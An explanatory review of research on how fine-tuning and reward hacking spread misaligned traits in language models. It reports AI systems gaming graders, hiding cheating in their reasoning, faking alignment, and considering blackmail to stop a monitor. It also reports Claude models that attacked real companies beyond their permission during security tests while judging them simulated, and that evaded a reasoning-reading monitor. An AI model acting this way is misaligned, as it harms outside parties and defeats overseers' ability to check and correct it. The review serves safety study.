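(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the rate rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

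A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 scores −0.25 because the drop is a quarter of the starting value.

To predict these effects before training, Liu and colleagues turned each value into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. Training on one value should promote others with similar lists. The simplest lists encoded the values' written descriptions, but their similarity barely predicted the measured spillover, with a rank correlation of only 0.05.

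The best lists came from the models' internal activity and reached 0.45. One such list is the persona vector, which is the difference between the untrained model's average activity when it answers a set of questions in line with the value and when it answers them against it. Encoding the text of these answers worked less well than using the activity, but much better than encoding the descriptions. Descriptions may fail because values that sound unrelated can lead to similar answers. For example, a value about tone and one about respecting personal choices might both produce answers with fewer warnings.

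Persona vectors built from the actual training data did little better than those built from general examples, so the missing information must lie elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

Persona vectors can also help predict how well a model returns to its trained values after an answer that goes against them. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted such an answer into the conversation and asked each model to continue. Models were better at returning to their values when the values in their set had more similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly predict how well models returned to them.

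As with the 24 traits, training another model predicted spillover much better than any of these representations did. The spillover matrices of different models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same, and at 0.58 to 0.69 when it differed. For preference training, the smaller OLMo model's matrix correlated at 0.93 with that of a model more than four times its size. A developer could therefore learn a lot about a large model by training a small one. Some of this agreement may come from drift, since a value that rises after almost any training would rise in every matrix.

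### Following one trait across subjects

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a single trait spreads beyond the subject of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some runs used unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others used sycophantic answers about law or medicine. The researchers then measured how often each model showed the same trait in the training subject and in others, such as cooking or home repairs. They also varied the training settings, including the size of the training steps and the amount of data.

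Each run produced an in-domain rate *p*_in and an out-of-domain rate *p*_out. The runs fell close to a straight line after a probit transform:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The intercept α and slope β depend on the trait and the pair of subjects.

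In an invented example, the line has an intercept of −0.3 and a slope of 0.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the transform converts that rate to 1, and the line gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.3. This converts back to an expected rate of about 62% unsafe answers to questions about home repairs. If the medical rate is 50%, the transform gives 0, the line gives −0.3, and the expected rate for home repairs is about 38%.

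With all five models together, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (an *R*² of 0.9) in each of the researchers' 14 main pairs of subjects. Most changes to training moved models along the line but did not change the line itself. For example, weaker training reduced unsafe advice about home repairs, but only by also reducing unsafe advice about medicine. Penalising large parameters and limiting the complexity of the update, two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, changed one model's slopes by at most 0.13.

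This seems to conflict with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which reports that emergent misalignment appears late, when a model has nearly mastered its narrow task, and that stopping early could often prevent it. A fixed line can produce a similar pattern if the intercept is low. With an intercept of −3 and a slope of 1, in-domain rates of 50%, 95% and 99% correspond to rates of 0.1%, 9% and 25% elsewhere. Most of the spread would then appear during the last small gains in the training subject.

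### Accuracy on models left out

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well each line predicted unseen models by fitting it to four of their five models and predicting the fifth. The median *R*² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so if the forecast was 62%, the actual figure could easily be 52% or 72%.

In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, *R*² was negative, meaning the line did worse than always guessing the fifth model's own average. The worst case was OLMo, trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking. Its rates on cooking hardly varied, and the line was typically off by 14 points. OLMo's line between extreme sports and medicine was also much flatter than the other models' lines, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66.

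The high *R*² of the combined fits is also partly due to how widely the runs varied. The largest training steps were a million times the size of the smallest, so some models learned almost nothing and others learned the trait thoroughly. When rates are spread this widely, a line can explain most of the variation and still be quite inaccurate for rates in the middle.

### The line's origin in image classification

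The probit line comes from research on image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models on familiar and unfamiliar images. Accuracy usually fell on the unfamiliar ones, but by a predictable amount. The line had an *R*² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The probit transform helps because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually pass that limit.

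Miller and colleagues showed how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose the images of two categories form bell-shaped clouds of points with centres at *μ* and −*μ* and a spread of *σ*. A linear classifier measures each point along some direction *θ* of length 1 and assigns it to one category or the other by its sign. Its accuracy is

Φ(*θ* · *μ* / *σ*)

If the new images have centres that are *a* times as far apart and a spread that is *c* times as large, the accuracy becomes

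Φ((*a* / *c*) × *θ* · *μ* / *σ*)

The transformed accuracy of every linear classifier is therefore multiplied by the same number, *a*/*c*, which is the slope of the line. With *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 1, a classifier with 84% accuracy on familiar images would get about 76% of the new ones right. The full argument also allows the centres to move in a random direction, which has very little effect when the data have many dimensions. The argument does not explain why rates of unsafe advice should also follow a line.

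The linear relationship also fails for some image classifiers. Networks that recognised tumours with 95% accuracy in samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Adding random noise to pictures gave an *R*² of only 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across the pixels in the same pattern as the pictures, as the theory would suggest. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that classifiers that do better on familiar images do worse on new ones. A linear relationship between two subjects therefore doesn't guarantee one between two others.

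### Training only the last layers

The choice of which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only three consecutive layers at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. The last three layers gave a flatter line than the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. The table applies these two slopes to the invented intercept of −0.3:

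| Unsafe answers in the training subject | Elsewhere, first layers trained | Elsewhere, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18% | 25% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 84% | 63% | 53% |
| 98% | 84% | 68% |

A flatter line means less spread only when the model has learned the trait well, and at low in-domain rates it can mean more. The intercepts may also differ, so the researchers compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. When both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

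The 28-point reduction probably overstates what a developer would gain, because it is measured against training only the first layers. Developers more often train the whole network, which can cause less spread than training only the first layers. When OLMo was trained on medical advice and tested on questions about extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first layers, 0.82 for the whole network and 0.69 for the last layers.

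It is not clear why later layers limit the spread. If they were poorly suited to storing a general tendency towards unsafe advice, adding such a tendency directly to a model's activity should produce the same pattern. When the researchers added a direction taken from an unsafe model, it had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope did not consistently rise or fall with depth.

The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. Models were about as sycophantic in new subjects as in the one they had trained on. In Mukherjee and colleagues' examples, a user states a mistaken belief and the model agrees, so the task is the same in law as in medicine, which may explain why sycophancy carried over. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that misalignment remained substantial in new subjects when the task stayed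 the same, but fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects.

### Why subjects are easier to predict than traits

The probit line looks much more successful than the forecasts of spillover between traits, partly because it uses more information. It requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, that model's in-domain rate, and results from other models for the same two subjects. The forecasts from Claude and the persona vectors had to be made before any fine-tuning. When Hunter and colleagues also used results from other models, their rank correlation was 0.71, while the comparable figures for Liu and colleagues were around 0.9.

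The line also predicts something easier than spillover between traits. A model that learns to give unsafe medical advice is very unlikely to become safer about home repairs, so the only uncertainty is how much the rate of unsafe advice will rise. The runs differed greatly in how thoroughly they had learned the trait, which the in-domain rate measures directly. A forecast of spillover between traits has to determine which traits will change and in which direction, and intuition can be misleading about this, as cooperation training shows.

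A shorter list of traits would simplify the problem. Hunter and colleagues looked for groups among 19 of their traits and found three that recurred in all three models. One combines narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and risk-seeking. Another contrasts care and agreeableness with punitiveness and spite, and the last combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. These groups accounted for only about half of the variation. Self-preservation belonged to none of them, although it was the worrying trait that harmless training raised most often. A developer who monitored one trait from each group could easily miss a rise in self-preservation.

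### Judges, shared data and single runs

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as unsafe or spiteful. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers both with their own instructions for the judge and with those from the original study of emergent misalignment. The judge classed 25.4% of the answers as unsafe with the researchers' instructions and 4.3% with the original ones. With both sets, the points fell near a line with a similar slope, and training the last layers made the line flatter. So the pattern does not depend on one set of instructions, but a line fitted with one set cannot convert rates measured with another. Training later layers also gave flatter slopes in a reading test scored against reference answers, without a judge.

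Hunter and colleagues had a second language model score 1,200 answers, and its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.92 overall and at 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. The researchers only spot-checked the scores against human opinion, so they could have missed errors that both judges make.

Shared training data may also make models look more alike than they are. The three models in Hunter and colleagues' study learned each trait from the same 50 answers, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had first drafted. Answers drafted by a model can carry that model's other traits. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary answers by Qwen3-8B, its traits moved towards Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. The effect was weaker with answers by GPT-4.1 mini, and no stronger than chance with answers by a Nemotron model.

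A correlation also means little without knowing the highest one possible. Persona vectors give the same similarity in both directions, so they cannot predict that training on honesty affects narcissism more than the reverse. Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting ceiling by comparing each spillover matrix with a version in which they had averaged the two directions. The correlation was 0.89, so one-way effects explain little of why persona vectors reached only 0.45. This ceiling is less impressive than it looks, because averaging keeps half of each original number. If the two directions have a correlation of *s*, the ceiling is roughly

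√((1 + *s*) / 2)

which is 0.71 even when they are unrelated. A ceiling of 0.89 implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two directions, still far above the 0.18 that Hunter and colleagues found for fine-tuning.

Hunter and colleagues use the agreement between their three models, which averaged 0.69, as the ceiling for forecasts that are the same for every model. They therefore consider the 0.32 correlation from human personality to be about half of what is predictable. The true ceiling is probably higher. If each model's matrix is a common pattern plus independent deviations, a perfect forecast of the common pattern would have a correlation of √0.69, or about 0.83, with each matrix. By that standard, human personality captures less than 40% of what is predictable.

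Some of those deviations may be pure chance, because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Chance can matter a great deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated fine-tuning with different random seeds, only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned. Random differences partly even out over hundreds of pairs of traits, but a single entry in the matrix, such as the effect of cooperation on compliance with harmful requests, is less certain, although that effect was positive in all three models.

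## Language-model agents, from reward hacking in training to recklessness on real systems

In the fine-tuning studies, researchers chose a trait and trained models on answers that showed it. Reinforcement learning can also teach a language model habits that nobody chose, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Developers use it to train agents that write and run code, use websites and send messages over hundreds of steps. The automatic checks that score this work are often flawed. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that quits before the tests run, which some checkers count as a pass.

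Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming, because the reward for these tasks is wrong. But the reward doesn't determine what else the model learns from cheating. A model could get full marks on a flawed coding task by learning to exploit that kind of test, to get the best score by any means, or to behave badly. OpenAI calls one such proxy goal reward-seeking, where the model works out what its grader rewards and pursues that instead of what its designers intended.

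### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that learning to cheat in training can lead to much broader misbehaviour. They trained models on coding environments from the company's real training that had known loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes either from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents, such as articles and blog posts. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also misbehaved on unrelated tests, where they pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

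Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because neither Claude's parameters nor the environments are public. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to repeat it with four open models, using programming-contest problems with three loopholes. Most models learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was uneven. The table shows how often some of the cheating models gave misaligned responses. The first three rows come from the most misaligned runs of their kind.

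| Model and source of the loopholes | General questions | Questions about alignment | Monitoring scenario | Colleague scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |

In the monitoring scenario, a company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In the colleague scenario, the model works for a trading firm that will expand the model's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can invent the offence. The small Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers closed the loopholes, so not all of this misbehaviour came from cheating.

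These models answered questions almost normally and misbehaved mostly when given tasks to carry out. Safety training on conversations is poorly suited to correcting this pattern, because the models' conversational behaviour already fits the training examples, which therefore do little to change how the models act as agents. Training on documents about aligned AI had a related limit in an OpenAI experiment. It raised alignment scores in situations close to those documents, but the improvement often disappeared in more realistic ones.

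*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the OpenAI result and reports a clearer effect of cheating in Llama 3.3 70B. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, with no such increase in runs where it never learned to.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can hide its cheating. When they penalised models more heavily for drifting from their original behaviour, some models wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. These models also appeared less misaligned, perhaps partly because misalignment is harder to detect when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

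### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from its training examples. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

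A simplified calculation shows why. Each Spanish example raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives Spanish. If the instruction raises *p* from 1% to 95%, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so each example raises the score much less. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, including insecure code. Misaligned answers became much rarer, though the models still wrote insecure code. For insecure code, a more specific instruction telling the model that its code often had subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention errors did not. The researchers think that users' legitimate reasons for wanting insecure code, as in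 the teaching control, also act as a kind of inoculation.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating, sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue. In one experiment, they trained a model only on programs written to pass a single visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, presumably because it had learned to write code and follow instructions without adopting the cheating. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording could have large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

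Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried for reward hacking learned through reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny obtained a similar result, with inoculated models that cheated but had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in a small Olmo model, and inoculated versions had the highest misalignment rates on two of their tests. However, they had used the penalty that seems to reduce measured misalignment, so there may have been little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

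A prompt can also easily bring back the misbehaviour in an inoculated model. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models could still become broadly misaligned when told "You write insecure code", an instruction that had not appeared in training. For some habits, suppression isn't enough. A model that stops agreeing with a user's mistake also has to correct it, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculated models rarely did so. More encouragingly, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no measurable interference when researchers combined inoculation with pre-training data chosen to promote good behaviour.

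### A belief that did not carry over

Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix loopholes. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating.

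Reinforcement learning on the flawed coding problems then made the model with the documents more misaligned than models without them. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers. Some of the increase came from the documents themselves, which had raised misalignment on one test before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test.

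Documents could shape later generalisation when they created a new association. After training on documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat also reasoned that way about ethics much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can add an association but could not override the one between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pre-training. They tested only one model and one training environment, and much more training on such documents might override it. Still, the model's stated views on reward hacking did not indicate how it would generalise.

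### Four incidents on real systems

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

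All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target in a fictional scenario. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. There were seven runs in total, four of them in one incident, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

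| Model | What it did | What its reasoning said about the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed | part of a simulation | the session timed out |
| Internal research model | broke into an unrelated company's system | part of a replica of the internet | it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional one | real, but part of the exercise | the system stopped responding |
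| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into a third party's system | part of the exercise | it ran out of its token allowance |

An early version of Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favoured evidence that let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they were doing.

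### Wrong beliefs and reckless goals

A model might attack a real company because it wrongly believes the company is simulated, or because it cares too little about the harm if the company is real. To see the difference, suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 to an agent, that the target is real with probability *p*, and that the agent gives the resulting harm a weight of *H*. It goes ahead if

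1 > *p* × *H*

An agent with *H* = 100 stops once *p* rises above 1%, while one with *H* = 1.1 continues until *p* is about 91%. A wrong belief is an error in *p*, and recklessness is a value of *H* that is too low. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a single attack, so they have to change the evidence and check whether the agent's actions change, much as they moved the coin in CoinRun.

Anthropic did this by replaying transcripts up to a chosen point, editing the evidence and letting the model continue. The last two columns show how often the models went ahead.

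| Model | Change | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | hints that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | an unambiguous statement that it was real | about 45% | 0% |
| Internal research model | a statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
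| Opus 4.7 | an operator's message prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Mythos 5 seems to have both faults. With the hints, the share of continuations mentioning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often as without them, which suggests a low *H*. An unambiguous statement that the target was real did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, so it was not pursuing the task regardless of the consequences. In 22% of those continuations, it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

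The model's beliefs were also poorly founded. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Researchers interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions could affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they could peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to its plan, then fell to about 15% as it carried on. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

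In terms of the formula, the goal of finishing seems to have lowered *p* as well as outweighing *H*. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also found weak signs in the network's internal activity that the model sometimes represented the environment as real while calling it simulated. The tool that translates this activity into words can produce false details, so the replays are stronger evidence.

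The internal research model fits the wrong-belief explanation better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, although it too favoured evidence that it was in a simulation. When researchers gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. But it may have stopped in the real incident by luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

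Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. Its mistake was about permission, which it claimed to have in 75% of answers. When asked who had granted it permission, it always conceded that it had none. It was reckless not to ask itself that question before acting.

These cases resemble goal misgeneralisation, because the models were meant to find the hidden data without harming outsiders, and they competently pursued it regardless of such harm. But the exercises did not clearly prohibit this harm, and flawed rewards in training may have contributed to the behaviour.

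### Training where everything was simulated

Anthropic could not find a single cause of this recklessness. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or program was simulated. A model that acts carefully on real systems could therefore behave the same in training as one that assumes every system is simulated. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation. However, milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so the training didn't obviously reward them.

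Anthropic had also built training tasks that taught the opposite lesson, by making a task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. These are distinguishing situations, since an agent that tries to finish at any cost earns less reward in them than one that respects limits. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them, and released the second because employees found it more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. A later comparison used a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 being the most biased reasoning. A version trained with a wider set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

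Reward hacking in training may also have contributed to the four incidents. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This shows that learning to reward hack can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the four incidents.

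### What outside assessors dispute

In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from these rates about real systems.

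Outside testers had already seen Mythos 5 misbehave in a separate incident, in which it had deliberately been given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

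Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. In its September assessment, Anthropic favours the training explanation, and its comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 supports this. The comparison was run in simulations, though, so it cannot rule out that the models recognised they were being tested.

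Recognising a test could also make a model behave better or worse. In small samples, Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned Olmo model it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than telling it to act ethically. The Claude models, by contrast, did more harm when they considered their surroundings fake. A model will therefore look safer than it is if it behaves better because it is being assessed, but may look more dangerous if it misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real.

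Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, instead emphasised a lack of monitoring, which he called the common failure in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, published before the September assessment. Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitors, itself a language model, would have caught the first three incidents. It would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, but it would have flagged the other two. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.
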